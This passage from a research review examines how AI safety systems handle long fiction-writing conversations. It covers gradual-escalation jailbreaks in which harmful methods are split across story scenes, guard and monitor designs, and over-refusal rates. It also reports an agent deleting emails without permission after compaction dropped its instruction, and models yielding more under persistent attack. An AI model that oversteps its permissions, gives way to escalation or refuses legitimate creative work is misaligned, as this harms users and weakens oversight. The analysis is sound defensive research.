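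The study also shows that a difference in length can easily be mistaken for a difference in risk. In CoSafe, the older attack dataset, every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison session has one, so counting turns separates them perfectly. The weighted sum appeared almost perfect on this dataset, but when the researchers compared the attacks with ordinary chats of the same length, its AUROC dropped to 0.083, meaning that the harmless chats nearly always scored higher than the attacks. Drift was responding to variety of topic rather than harm. CRA-Net reached 0.992 on the same comparison, but a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks still wrongly flagged 45% of the harmless chats.

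Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, found the same problem with trajectory profiling, which treats a conversation as a path through a space of meanings and measures the path's shape. They generated 7,525 gradual attacks and tried to predict which would succeed. Their AUROC was 0.991, but successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight. When they compared only the first six turns of attacks that had lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. By their estimate, length accounted for 95.1% of the original separation (measured on a squared scale). The first two turns still gave some signal, with an AUROC of 0.61. The study included no harmless conversations, so the results don't show whether the path of a novel looks different from the path of an attack.

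In one type of attack studied by Mishra and colleagues, which resembles role-play, the user gets the model to adopt a character and then requests harmful content within the role. The harmless twins set up the same character but make creative requests. The weighted sum scored 0.268, so it usually rated the creative session as riskier than the attack. CRA-Net scored 0.864, and two guard models that read the full transcript scored 1.000. But these were short sessions built from templates, and telling the attacks from their harmless twins is much easier than judging a campaign of 300 turns.

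The signals are also fairly slow to compute. On an ordinary processor, they took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn session and 1,743 milliseconds per turn in a 128-turn session, because the software recalculated them over the growing conversation. A small guard model took 84 milliseconds to read a whole eight-turn transcript.

### TRACE

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained the model that writes the replies to judge the conversation first. Before each reply, it reads everything up to the latest message and writes a structured assessment:

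1. It lists any of eleven signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or splitting a task into innocent parts.
2. It makes the best case for a harmless reading and the best case for a harmful one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It chooses an action. Scores of 1 and 2 mean ALLOW, 3 means CAUTION (a limited answer), and 4 and 5 mean DECLINE.

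TRACE's two competing readings are its most promising feature for fiction. With a single risk score, any strong sign of danger would be a reason to refuse, but in TRACE a strong harmless explanation can shift the decision back towards helping. The outline would support that explanation for Ruddock's letter.

The training data contained 7,000 conversations. Miah and colleagues generated 4,000 adversarial ones with five automated attack methods and took 2,400 benign ones on non-sensitive topics from public collections, including WildChat. The remaining 600 were sensitive but benign. To make these, they took prompts that look alarming but that a model should answer, and invented up to three earlier exchanges that escalated towards each one. These examples teach the model that a conversation can move towards a sensitive subject without becoming an attack, but they make up less than 9% of the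 data.

The researchers split the conversations into one example per turn and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the assessments for TRACE to learn from. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to imitate these assessments. Then they rewarded it for accurate scores, correctly identified signs and replies that matched the right action. They penalized underestimating the risk by one point twice as heavily as overestimating it by one, which tilts the model slightly towards caution.

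Across seven attack methods, attackers succeeded on average with 14.5% of 120 harmful requests against the model with TRACE, compared with 74.9% against the same model without it and 31.4% against STAIR, the best competing defence. The model with TRACE also fully answered 93.3% of harmless but sensitive-looking prompts, about the same as the original model's 93.0%, compared with 53.1% for STAIR.

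Those harmless prompts were single messages, however, so they show that TRACE doesn't overreact to an alarming question at the start of a conversation, but not how it responds after thirty dark scenes. Miah and colleagues also examined longer benign conversations, and TRACE almost never reported signs of manipulation in them. In attacks, the share of turns with at least one sign rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% by the seventh. The contrast is impressive, but the benign conversations were ordinary chats on non-sensitive topics, which have little in common with a thriller.

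Fiction is also at a disadvantage because one of the eleven signs is wrapping a request in fiction or role-play. Every request in the thriller could show that sign, and a darker chapter could also show gradual escalation. TRACE might still judge the requests correctly by weighing the harmless interpretation, but the study did not test this.

The assessment averaged 251 tokens per turn in benign conversations and 521 in attacks, rising to 640 when TRACE chose CAUTION. Assessing forty scenes would therefore take about 10,000 to 26,000 tokens, on top of those used to read the history.

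### Shortening the history

Compressing the history of a long conversation reduces the compute needed to check it. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) discards the model's replies and turns the user's messages into a list for a guard model to classify. This cut the text from 3,231 tokens to 173 per conversation. The best combination, Qwen3Guard with a hyphen-bulleted list, caught 93.8% of attacks, compared with 54.9% for Qwen3Guard on full conversations.

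The format affected the results more than it should have. Qwen3Guard caught only 33.6% when the format used numbers instead of hyphens. LlamaGuard caught 75.1% on full conversations but only 17% to 25% on compressed ones. Kim tested LlamaGuard for false alarms on only 93 harmless conversations and found a rate of 1% to 2%.

Kim's example is a user who is writing a crime novel and asks how the antagonist avoids detection, then asks for "specific technical details". The compressed version keeps those three requests and drops the replies. A guard model could detect that the requests are becoming more technical, but not whether the chatbot supplied a working method or a vague paragraph. In most AI fiction the replies are the story, so this compression discards the work itself. Kim acknowledges that the discarded text may matter for safety.

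Hierarchical summarisation keeps information about both the individual outputs and the work as a whole. Sumers and colleagues developed it to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer, not for fiction. One model reduces each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened. A second step combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report with a harm rating and references to typical interactions. Human reviewers read the report first, then the cited interactions and a random sample.

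Reviewers judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, though its instructions did not specifically mention them. The quality of the combined reports was harder to measure.

The format suits a novel, since forty summaries of 300 tokens come to only 12,000 tokens. But an error rate of 4% would mean one or two unreliable summaries per book, and "Ruddock burns down the warehouse" could accurately summarise either a harmless scene or a set of instructions. A summariser for fiction would need to record how usable any technical detail is and group interactions by project, not by user. The method reviews usage afterwards, so it can't prevent a harmful reply. Keeping the history also creates privacy risks.

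### Combining hard limits with project-level judgement

A practical system needs more than one rule to handle both a forbidden scene and a harmful series. *HRGuard* (2026), which looks for manipulation in relationships between people and chatbots, combines three. It intervenes if the current turn scores at least 5, if a running score that fades over time reaches 6, or if a turn matches a pattern on a list of hard triggers. A five-turn conversation can require up to ten judgements, because the system can check both the user's messages and the model's replies.

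Letting any trigger block a reply is risky for fiction, because each one adds its own false blocks. The steady thriller would pass the item check and still fail on the running score. A better arrangement for long creative work would give each level a different power:

1. A hard limit blocks the item outright.
2. A high item score or a high running score sends the scene to a second check, but does not block it.
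3. The second check reads the scene with the outline and relevant earlier scenes, then allows it, limits it or refuses it.

Suppose the first check wrongly flags 5% of legitimate scenes. If every flagged scene were blocked and errors were independent, 87% of forty-scene novels would lose at least one legitimate scene. If the second check wrongly confirms one in ten of these false alarms, the false-block rate falls to 0.5%, and 18% of novels lose a legitimate scene. But requiring both checks to agree also lets more abuse through. If each catches 90% of harmful scenes, together they catch about 81%. Hard limits avoid this loss because they don't depend on the second check.

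The system also needs a way to stop flagging a project that reviewers have approved. If reviewers approve the steady thriller at scene 11 but leave its running score unchanged, every remaining scene triggers another review. If they reset the score to zero, it passes 2 again only at scenes 22 and 33, so the whole book needs three reviews instead of thirty.

The response can also vary. Mishra and colleagues recommend starting with a warning and a request for clarification, then adding obstacles such as confirmations, then switching to a more cautious model. They recommend ending the session only if the risk persists. TRACE's CAUTION option could suit the fire in scene 23.

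Changing what the running score counts may help most. A score for violence rises because the book is a thriller, while a score for usable detail would stay near zero unless the scenes supplied parts of a working method. The accumulated-information signal could be adapted to track the steps of a dangerous procedure. In Mishra and colleagues' example settings, half a profile of equally sensitive facts counts as an eighth of the maximum risk, and a complete profile counts as the maximum. With the same calculation, Ruddock's cruelty would have little effect on the score, but the score would rise sharply as the arsonist's method neared completion. None of these studies tested such a score, and it would need a classifier that can detect a real method inside a story.

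## Telling a darkening plot from gradual misuse

Things usually get worse for the characters as a thriller goes on. Ruddock sends a threatening letter in scene 12 and kills a man in scene 23, and few readers would want him to become gentler in between. *Gradual escalation* means moving in small steps towards content that a model would have refused if the user had asked for it at the start. The novelist can fit that definition without meaning to, because a model might refuse Ruddock's letter as an opening request but write it after eleven scenes about him.

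People who want forbidden material can start with something harmless, ask for slightly more each time, and treat every reply as a precedent for the next. Novelists also build each scene on the last one, and their stories can start mildly and end darkly too. A detection algorithm that measures only rising risk will therefore flag both.

Some legitimate stories are also dark from the start. Many of the Character.AI set-ups that Kieserman and colleagues studied resembled romantic fiction, where a threatening mafia boss is a stock character, so his threats are weak evidence about the user. The escalation may also come from the bot, as some users complained that bots escalated the violence or sex. Before treating rising risk as evidence against a user, a moderator should check whether the requests or the replies escalated first.

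### Three harms that need different tests

A story can grow very dark without harming anyone. Moderators have reason to step in if it contains details that someone could use to cause real harm or material that the rules forbid in any context. They also have reason to step in if it is no longer only a story, for example because the user is harassing a real person through it or because it is worsening the user's own crisis.

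| Harm | How it could occur in the thriller | What a moderator needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Usable real-world detail | The scenes together give a working method for arson | Whether the collected details would work outside the book |
| Content forbidden in itself | A scene sexualises the shopkeeper's daughter | The scene, plus any facts needed to establish her age |
| A vehicle for something else | The shopkeeper is the user's real neighbour, under her own name | Facts about real people, or about the user |

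Usable detail has little to do with tone. A cheerful story that contains a working method for arson is more dangerous than a bleak one that doesn't.

A hard limit applies to forbidden content however the story reached it, but recognising a violation may still require context. If scene 2 gives a character's age as 15 and scene 30 doesn't mention it, a filter that reads only scene 30 can miss the violation. Filters can miss explicit signs too. Kieserman and colleagues found a public Character.AI bot whose description called it a paedophile, although the platform screens these descriptions for banned keywords. The bot was still there several months after they reported it.

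A story that serves another purpose may contain neither instructions nor forbidden material. For example, a user might give the shopkeeper a former partner's name, street and job, then post each humiliating chapter where that person will see it. A stranger reading the chapters would notice nothing unusual. A story can also harm the person writing it. If the novelist is in despair and starts giving a character their own plans and farewell messages, the danger comes from the novelist's situation, and an identical chapter by someone else could be harmless. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* describes a lawsuit in which a family alleges that a Character.AI chatbot sometimes reinforced a teenager's suicidal talk.

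The best experimental evidence on the use of fiction to convey harmful content comes from picture stories. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) opens with two illustrations from a 1936 Nazi children's book. Each shows a fairly ordinary scene, but together they accuse a Jewish lawyer of growing rich by ruining his clients. The researchers adapted 55 stories from an internet forum into sequences of two to five panels that likewise seem ordinary one at a time but are hateful together. They made versions in two languages and three visual styles, and ran each version three times on five image models. Of the sequences that a model finished, more than 80% conveyed the intended hateful message, and for the strongest model 99% did.

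Existing safety tools mostly missed them. The best dedicated safety model detected 34.9%. A monitor that read all the user's requests up to that point detected 97.3%. It wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless counterparts, which kept the panels and much of the surface content but removed the hateful meaning.

This is encouraging for context-aware moderation because the monitor had to separate stories that looked alike, but the stories were very short and the researchers wrote the harmless versions themselves. Artificial harmless examples can make a detector look better than it is. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a detector whose threshold was set on artificial harmless chats wrongly flagged more than 90% of harmless conversations from WildChat.

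### Would it be acceptable as a first request?

One way to counter gradual escalation is to imagine that the current request had opened the conversation. If the model would have refused it then, the earlier scenes shouldn't make it acceptable now. The test takes little effort and is easy to explain, and it stops a user from turning small concessions into large ones.

The test blocks Ruddock's letter, a legitimate scene that looks like real extortion without the book. It also lets the arsonist's misuse through, since each small question would be harmless as an opening request.

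A fairer test is whether the model would write the scene in a new conversation if it also had the outline and character sheet. The letter should then pass. This test doesn't catch the arsonist, who copied the same outline, but it removes any advantage gained merely from a long conversation.

### Does the detail exceed what the scene needs?

Misuse often requires more precision than fiction does. A reader of scene 23 has to believe that Ruddock can start a fire, but doesn't need to learn how to start one. If a vague or invented detail would work just as well in the scene, the real one is there for some other reason.

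*RoleFUZZER* (2026), a study of how well models keep to role-play instructions, includes a related standard called "genre-appropriate intensity". Under this standard, the model should create menace through implication, threat and consequence. Explicit anatomical or sensory detail of torture or gore is a clear breach, while drifting towards physical detail where implication would be enough is a partial one.

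That standard limits how graphic a scene is, not how useful it would be to someone planning real harm. An arsonist might learn more from a dry sentence about timing than from a long description of burns. A service for general audiences may want to limit both kinds of detail, but only limiting the useful kind protects people outside the story. A novelist writing horror for adults could reasonably object to limits on graphic detail, because some horror depends on explicit description.

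The test also gives the wrong answer for some scenes in the thriller. Suppose a fire investigator testifies alongside the shopkeeper in scene 38 and explains how she knew that someone had set the fire. Readers of courtroom fiction enjoy sound reasoning, so an invented explanation would weaken the scene. The novelist has a real use for technical accuracy, even if the model should still hold some of it back. Users also design their own scenes, so they can create a need for almost any detail. The arsonist, for example, can write a scene in which Ruddock trains an apprentice, and then every step of the method serves the plot.

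### Do the plot and characters still develop?

When someone uses a story only as cover, the characters may stop wanting anything, consequences may disappear, and the requests may become a list of technical questions with Ruddock's name attached. A moderator could treat this loss of interest in the story as a warning sign.

But the novelist might spend a week on the warehouse fire, requesting twelve versions to get the pace right. The story doesn't develop during that week, because revision is repetitive. The WildChat users who repeatedly requested the same scene would also fail a test for development, though most of them seem to have wanted only another version.

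An arsonist can easily pass this test by asking for a scene about Ruddock's divorce between two questions about fires, since chatbots produce subplots with almost no effort from the user. The hateful picture stories also develop from panel to panel, and their message depends on that development. The test is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and a service that relied on it would mostly be judging how well users construct plots.

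### Would the text be harmful outside the story?

The moderator can also read a passage apart from the rest of the book and consider what a stranger could do with it. Scene 23 passes, however brutal it is, if it contains no working method. OpenAI's rule on dangerous instructions works the same way.

Ruddock's letter is again a difficult case. An extortionist could change the names and send it, but the letter would add little to what they could already do. The test works better if it measures how much extra harm the passage makes possible.

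To catch the arsonist, a moderator would have to collect the technical details from all forty scenes and read them together without the plot. Even then, the test wouldn't reveal that the shopkeeper is a real person, and a humiliating chapter about her seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know this.

### Matching the tests to the harms

None of these tests works for every harm, but each has a use. Cases of usable detail should turn on whether the collected details would cause extra harm outside the book. If they would, asking what the scene needs can help the model see which details to cut while keeping the fire. The first-request test is a better reason to look again than to refuse. Plot development can support a conclusion that rests on other evidence, but it shouldn't decide a case by itself.

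When a story has become a vehicle for something outside the fiction, the evidence is more personal. It might be a private individual's full name and address, a statement that someone will receive the chapter, or a moment when the user stops speaking as a character and describes their own life. These signs can also mislead, because novelists borrow from people they know and a first-person narrator can sound exactly like a user in distress. If the model can't tell whether the user is in distress, it can pause the fiction and ask how they are. Asking interrupts a writer only briefly, whereas a refusal may keep them from finishing the scene or leave someone in crisis without an answer.

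*RoleFUZZER*'s standard for such pauses is that when a player gives an explicit safety signal, the model should immediately reduce the intensity or stop, though it may stay lightly in character. Acknowledging the signal but continuing at much the same intensity counts against the model, as does giving a generic lecture about policy when a short pause would be enough. The standard relies on the player to signal, which someone in a real crisis may not do.

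### Pairs of dialogues that share a beginning or an end

To test whether models can tell innocent paths from harmful ones, researchers need conversations that differ as little as possible except in the user's purpose. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses such conversations, built around 752 everyday photographs. Each dialogue has three user messages and comes in a safe and an unsafe version.

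The two versions of each escalation dialogue share their first two messages and differ only in the third. In one pair about hikers near a cliff edge, the last question shows concern for safety in one version and an intention to cause an accident in the other. The researchers removed candidates in which any single message was openly unsafe, so a first-request test would clear nearly all the harmful escalation dialogues.

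The context-switch dialogues reverse this design. Each has two versions, whose first messages state a harmful aim in one and an innocent aim in the other, and whose next two messages are the same. A filter that reads only the last message gives both versions the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

The escalation pairs also show the problem with refusing early. After two messages, the innocent and harmful users have written the same words, so a model that refuses then refuses both. If it waits until after the third message, it has helped someone whose purpose was by then apparent. The right time to change course is at the third message, when the two conversations diverge, but in a forty-scene thriller nobody marks that point in advance.

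Liu and colleagues tested fifteen models that can read both images and text. They did not publish rates of late refusal or over-refusal. Instead, another model scored each harmful dialogue from 1 to 5 for safety and each harmless one from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The models also answered multiple-choice questions about the user's aim, with four options. These are some of the results for the escalation dialogues:

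| Model | Aim correctly identified, harmless | Aim correctly identified, harmful | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 75% | 3.40 | 3.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 63% | 2.45 | 3.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 83% | 4.32 | 3.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94% | 56% | 2.25 | 3.53 |

A model that refuses too late, after helping with the harmful third question, gets a lower safety score, and one that refuses too often gets a lower helpfulness score. But both scores also reflect other errors. The safety score also falls when a model refuses the innocent early questions, and the helpfulness score also falls when its answers are vague or mistaken. The columns on the user's aim are easier to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 was more cautious than GPT-5.2. It misread fewer of the harmful dialogues (17% against 25%) but more of the harmless ones (23% against 8%).

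Most of the commercial models did better when the user stated the aim at the start. By our calculation, the seven commercial models' average safety score rose from 3.35 to 3.87, while the eight open models' average stayed at about 2.4. GPT-5.2 scored 4.50 for safety and 4.15 for helpfulness. Opus scored 4.00 for safety but only 2.75 for helpfulness. In the examples that Liu and colleagues examined by hand, several models refused the openly harmful first message but then answered follow-up questions that served the same aim. A model could fail in a similar way if an arsonist mentioned a real building, was refused, and returned to the subject through Ruddock.

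The researchers also added five existing defences to one of the open models, Qwen3-VL-8B. The most successful, a short fixed text attached to every request, raised its safety score on the escalation dialogues from 2.42 to 3.74 and barely changed its helpfulness. On the context-switch dialogues, its safety score also rose, but the share of harmful aims it correctly identified fell from 76% to 54%. This is risky for a novelist, because a model that becomes more careful without understanding users better may respond to the darkness of a scene and overlook its purpose.

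These dialogues were only three messages long and concerned photographs, not fiction, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But the design would transfer well to long stories. Researchers could keep the first thirty-nine scenes of a story the same and write two versions of the fortieth, one that resolves the plot and one that completes a harmful method. Or they could keep the last scenes the same and change the aim stated at the start.

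### When the model itself changes

The user and the story can change over a long conversation, and so can the model's standards. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The same weakness could affect a novelist who has asked for nothing improper if the model starts adding details in scene 35 that it would have left out of scene 5.

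*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* measured a decline of this kind in three open models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful requests, about medical treatment or weapons. A guard model rated 85% to 100% of first replies safe, 38% to 61% of sixth replies, and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. The simulated user's messages became milder while the replies kept getting worse, which suggests that earlier concessions were influencing later ones. The results are a warning about long conversations, but they don't provide an estimate of the decline for novels because the experiment involved a determined attacker and no fiction.

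Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, tested whether stories alone can affect how models answer moral questions. They collected 300 negative narratives: 100 about killings, adapted from real criminal cases, and 200 about everyday wrongs such as deception, violence and breaches of privacy. They gave ten models narratives from this set, followed by a standard multiple-choice test on morality. Average accuracy fell by between 12% and 31%. GPT-4.1-mini dropped from 60% to 49% after the violent narratives, and Mistral-7B from 53% to 39%, while one larger model barely changed.

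First-person stories had a stronger effect than third-person versions of the same events. The extra errors came mostly on questions with no clear answer and questions about vulnerable people. Some models became over-defensive and condemned harmless everyday behaviour, while others became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing. After several chapters in Ruddock's voice, one model might refuse an acceptable scene and another might allow too much.

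The comparison condition contained no story, so some of the drop may come from giving the models a lot of irrelevant text. The difference between the first-person and third-person versions suggests that content matters too. A worse score on a moral quiz doesn't show that a model would reveal a method for arson.

Yu and colleagues' counselling examples are closer to the third harm. After reading stories about bullying and abandonment, some models stopped encouraging a distressed student to seek support and recommended emotional detachment instead, though their replies broke no obvious rule. A novelist who asks for personal advice after working on a bleak chapter could get a bleaker answer than someone who starts a new conversation. One remedy the researchers suggest is to reset the context periodically, but this could also remove the plot details the model needs to continue the novel.

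Ordinary writing help may cause less drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in three open models that shows how close a model is to its usual role as a helpful assistant. In simulated conversations of up to fifteen turns, the models stayed close to that role when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness.

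Requests to edit or refine text kept the models in their usual role, while requests to write in a specific authorial voice moved them away from it. Copy-editing scene 23 should therefore cause less drift than asking the model to speak as Ruddock. Leaving the role isn't necessarily harmful. A model moved about equally far from its role when playing an angel or a demon, but it gave more harmful answers to the next question as the demon.

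Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicted a model's position much better than its previous position did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the steady decline under a persistent attacker, because the studies measured different things and each new message also reflects what came before. If the latest message matters most, a calm editorial request between violent scenes might bring the model back to its usual role.

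The researchers also tried limiting how far the model's internal activity could move from the assistant role. This reduced harmful responses to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. However, none of those tests measured fiction writing. A model held close to the assistant role might write a less convincing Ruddock, which would damage the story even if the model never refused a request.

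According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI said after its 2025 statement that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI described further training to recognise risk that emerges over time. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how often the model still responds unsafely. OpenAI also found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats when the model had notes about earlier warning signs, but a crime novel with a suicidal character would be a harder test.

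To check whether the story or the model has changed, a developer can submit the same request in three ways: alone, in a new conversation with the outline and relevant scenes, and at the end of the original conversation. Suppose the request is for a brutal scene 36. If the model refuses it alone but writes it when given the outline and scenes, the context has made the difference, as it should for a novel. If the model refuses both of those versions but writes the scene in the original conversation, the length or tone of that conversation has probably weakened its safeguards. The developer would need to run each version several times, because replies vary. The comparison can't expose the arsonist, who has the same outline and can supply the same scenes.

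## Keeping decisions consistent from chapter to chapter

A chatbot may write Ruddock's letter on Tuesday and refuse a nearly identical letter on Friday. This inconsistency has four common causes, which a developer can tell apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | What differs between the two attempts | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing the writer can see | Send the identical request several times |
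| Wording | The phrasing, but not the meaning | Reword the request and keep everything else the same |
| Lost context | What the model still has from earlier scenes | Restore the missing outline or scenes |
| A new model or filter | The software | Send a saved request to both versions |

### Chance and rounding

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. If a scene and a refusal are both plausible replies, the first few words can determine which one the writer gets.

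Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or full answer) on different attempts. Verdicts varied most on borderline requests. In a closer look at one model, most requests about copyrighted text got inconsistent verdicts, while none of the 15 about self-harm did. None of the requests came from novelists, but a dark scene in a legitimate book is often borderline too.

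If a model refuses a certain scene with probability r on each independent attempt, two identical requests get different answers with probability 2r(1 − r). That is 4% when r is 2% and 50% when r is 50%. The chance of at least one acceptance in k attempts is 1 − rᵏ, so if the model refuses four times out of five, a user who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting the scene, whether that user is a novelist or an extortionist.

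Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Larsen still found changed verdicts on 5% to 12% of requests, though some were errors by the model that judged the replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the replies can differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The reply to a novelist's request could therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service.

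Separate classifiers may give more consistent decisions. Kim, Wang and colleagues ran three of them repeatedly on counselling transcripts, and the overall verdicts rarely changed. If a repeated request gets varying answers, the model that writes the scene is a more likely cause than the filter that checks it.

### The same meaning in different words

Rewording a text can change whether a filter flags it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase short texts, then compared six guard models' verdicts on the versions. Of the texts that a guard had rated clearly safe, fewer than 1% had an ordinary paraphrase that the guard rated unsafe. When the paraphrases imitated Shakespeare, a pirate, a legal document or an overly dramatic speaker, the share rose to between 6% and 49%, depending on the guard.

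Style can also make a text look safer. One guard gave a statement against displaying the Mexican flag in the United States a safety score of 0.21, but gave a version in pirate speech 0.85. This matters for novels, which often use distinctive voices, even though the test texts were not stories. Some of the changed verdicts may have been correct, because the model that checked the paraphrases sometimes accepted pairs with different meanings.

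Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a text similar scores. This greatly reduced the changes for ordinary paraphrases. But for clearly safe texts in the unusual styles, changed verdicts became more common in three of the six guards, so a historical novelist might see no benefit.

### What the persona study found

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared wording with other possible causes of false refusals. They gave 16 open models three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating a text's politeness, and rating its offensiveness. Each request asked how a certain kind of person, such as "a Muslim person" or "a woman", would answer. The 15 personas and nine phrasings made 135 combinations, so they drew ten at random for each text.

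| Task | Lowest false-refusal rate | Highest | Average of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0% | 12.56% | 1.37% |
| Politeness | 0% | 35.69% | 5.64% |
| Offensiveness | 0% | 87.36% | 14.68% |

The choice of model had the largest influence, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing. Personas still mattered a lot for some models. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% of the offensiveness requests that mentioned a persona and none of those that didn't. Across models, requests about a Black or white person led to the most refusals, and requests about an able-bodied person led to the fewest.

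For fiction, the most useful lesson is that an identity label can change a decision even when the task stays the same. A developer could test this by giving Ruddock's shopkeeper a different religion or race and resubmitting the scene. The low rank of phrasing is less reassuring, because the nine phrasings changed only the instructions, whereas Pinneri and Louizos changed the text the guard had to judge. Several models also refused far more often when they could answer freely than when they had to choose a label, and a request for a scene is always open-ended.

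The percentages themselves don't carry over, because the models were small, each request stood alone, and the personas were one-line labels rather than characters with a history. The researchers also counted refusals by matching opening words such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". That method would count a scene that opens with a character's apology as a refusal.

### When the story's facts drop out

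When a project outgrows the model's context window (the text it can process at once), some services, such as ChatGPT, cut older messages. Others use *compaction*, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the history.

Suppose a novelist introduces two lovers in scene 4, aged 34 and 36, who meet at evening classes. When the conversation is compacted, the summary records only that two students meet at school and fall in love. If the novelist asks for a kiss in scene 30, a model that has only the summary may refuse this acceptable request because the lovers could be children. Compaction can also hide a violation if the summary omits the age of a character who is 15.

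Summaries tend to lose this kind of detail because they mostly cover what happens next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, added standing instructions to long chats and records of automated tasks, then had several systems shorten these texts. On average, only 17% of the instructions remained. In a separate test, they asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but wait for approval before acting. It deleted none before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

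Repeated summaries make the loss worse. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested coding agents on tasks with three rules against cheating (*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). About one rule was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A novel's plot resembles a description of what to build, while a detail like "both lovers are adults" is closer to the instructions that disappear.

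A fact's position in the history also affects whether a summary keeps it. Most of the summarising models that Wang and colleagues tested kept instructions better when the instructions came near the end, but novelists usually paste in the outline and character sheet at the start.

A long history can change a model's decisions even if none of it has been cut. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds and inserted test questions at different points. Every dialogue fitted inside the context window. As interviews with the characters went on, the models refused more harmless questions, especially ones about public or fictional people. Refusals did not increase in this way when the user had been asking for practical help. The models also drifted out of character.

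It is hard to predict whether a longer context will make a model refuse more or less often. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to harmful tasks for agents. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10%. Refusals can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of questions that contained a false assumption when the context was short, but 89.6% at 128,000 tokens.

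### Updates in the middle of a book

A company can replace the model, change the filter or adjust a threshold between two chapters. A new model can refuse requests much more or less often than the old one. On the persona study's offensiveness task, refusals fell from 87% with Llama 2 13B to 23% with Llama 3 8B, but rose from 0.2% with Gemma 7B to 13% with Gemma 2 9B.

Writers have complained about such changes. In *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one writer describes a refusal to write possession-style speech for a story about a parasitic magical creature. The writer says nothing warned of the new restrictions "until you slam into them in the middle of writing". In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a user reports that the filter allowed a role-play eight days after blocking the same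 fantasy, and also describes refusals after two or three hours of accepted role-play. These complaints are anecdotal, and chance or lost context could explain some of them.

### One character in forty panels

If the novelist turns the thriller into a graphic novel, the same problem arises with images, because the shopkeeper must be the same adult in every panel. A filter that estimates age from each image separately might accept a panel that shows her at the counter and reject one that shows her from behind in a raincoat. A character sheet with her age could settle ambiguous drawings. The filter should still reject an image that plainly shows a child, whatever age is on the sheet, because otherwise anyone could get round a hard limit by typing "aged 30".

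A single set of rules for all images helps only partly. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, applies the same categories of harm to new images, edited images, combined images and edits over several turns. Its violence rules prohibit threats and brandished weapons, even without blood, but allow scenes in which someone calms a conflict. Under those rules, the panel in which Ruddock threatens the shopkeeper would fail and the one in which she talks him down would pass. Both verdicts follow the rules consistently, but together they would remove the conflict from the comic.

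The order of the panels can also change their meaning. If the two pictures of the lawyer in the 1936 children's book swapped places, his clients would go from poor to prosperous and the accusation would disappear. But a filter that scores each picture separately, then takes the highest score or the average, gives both versions the same result.

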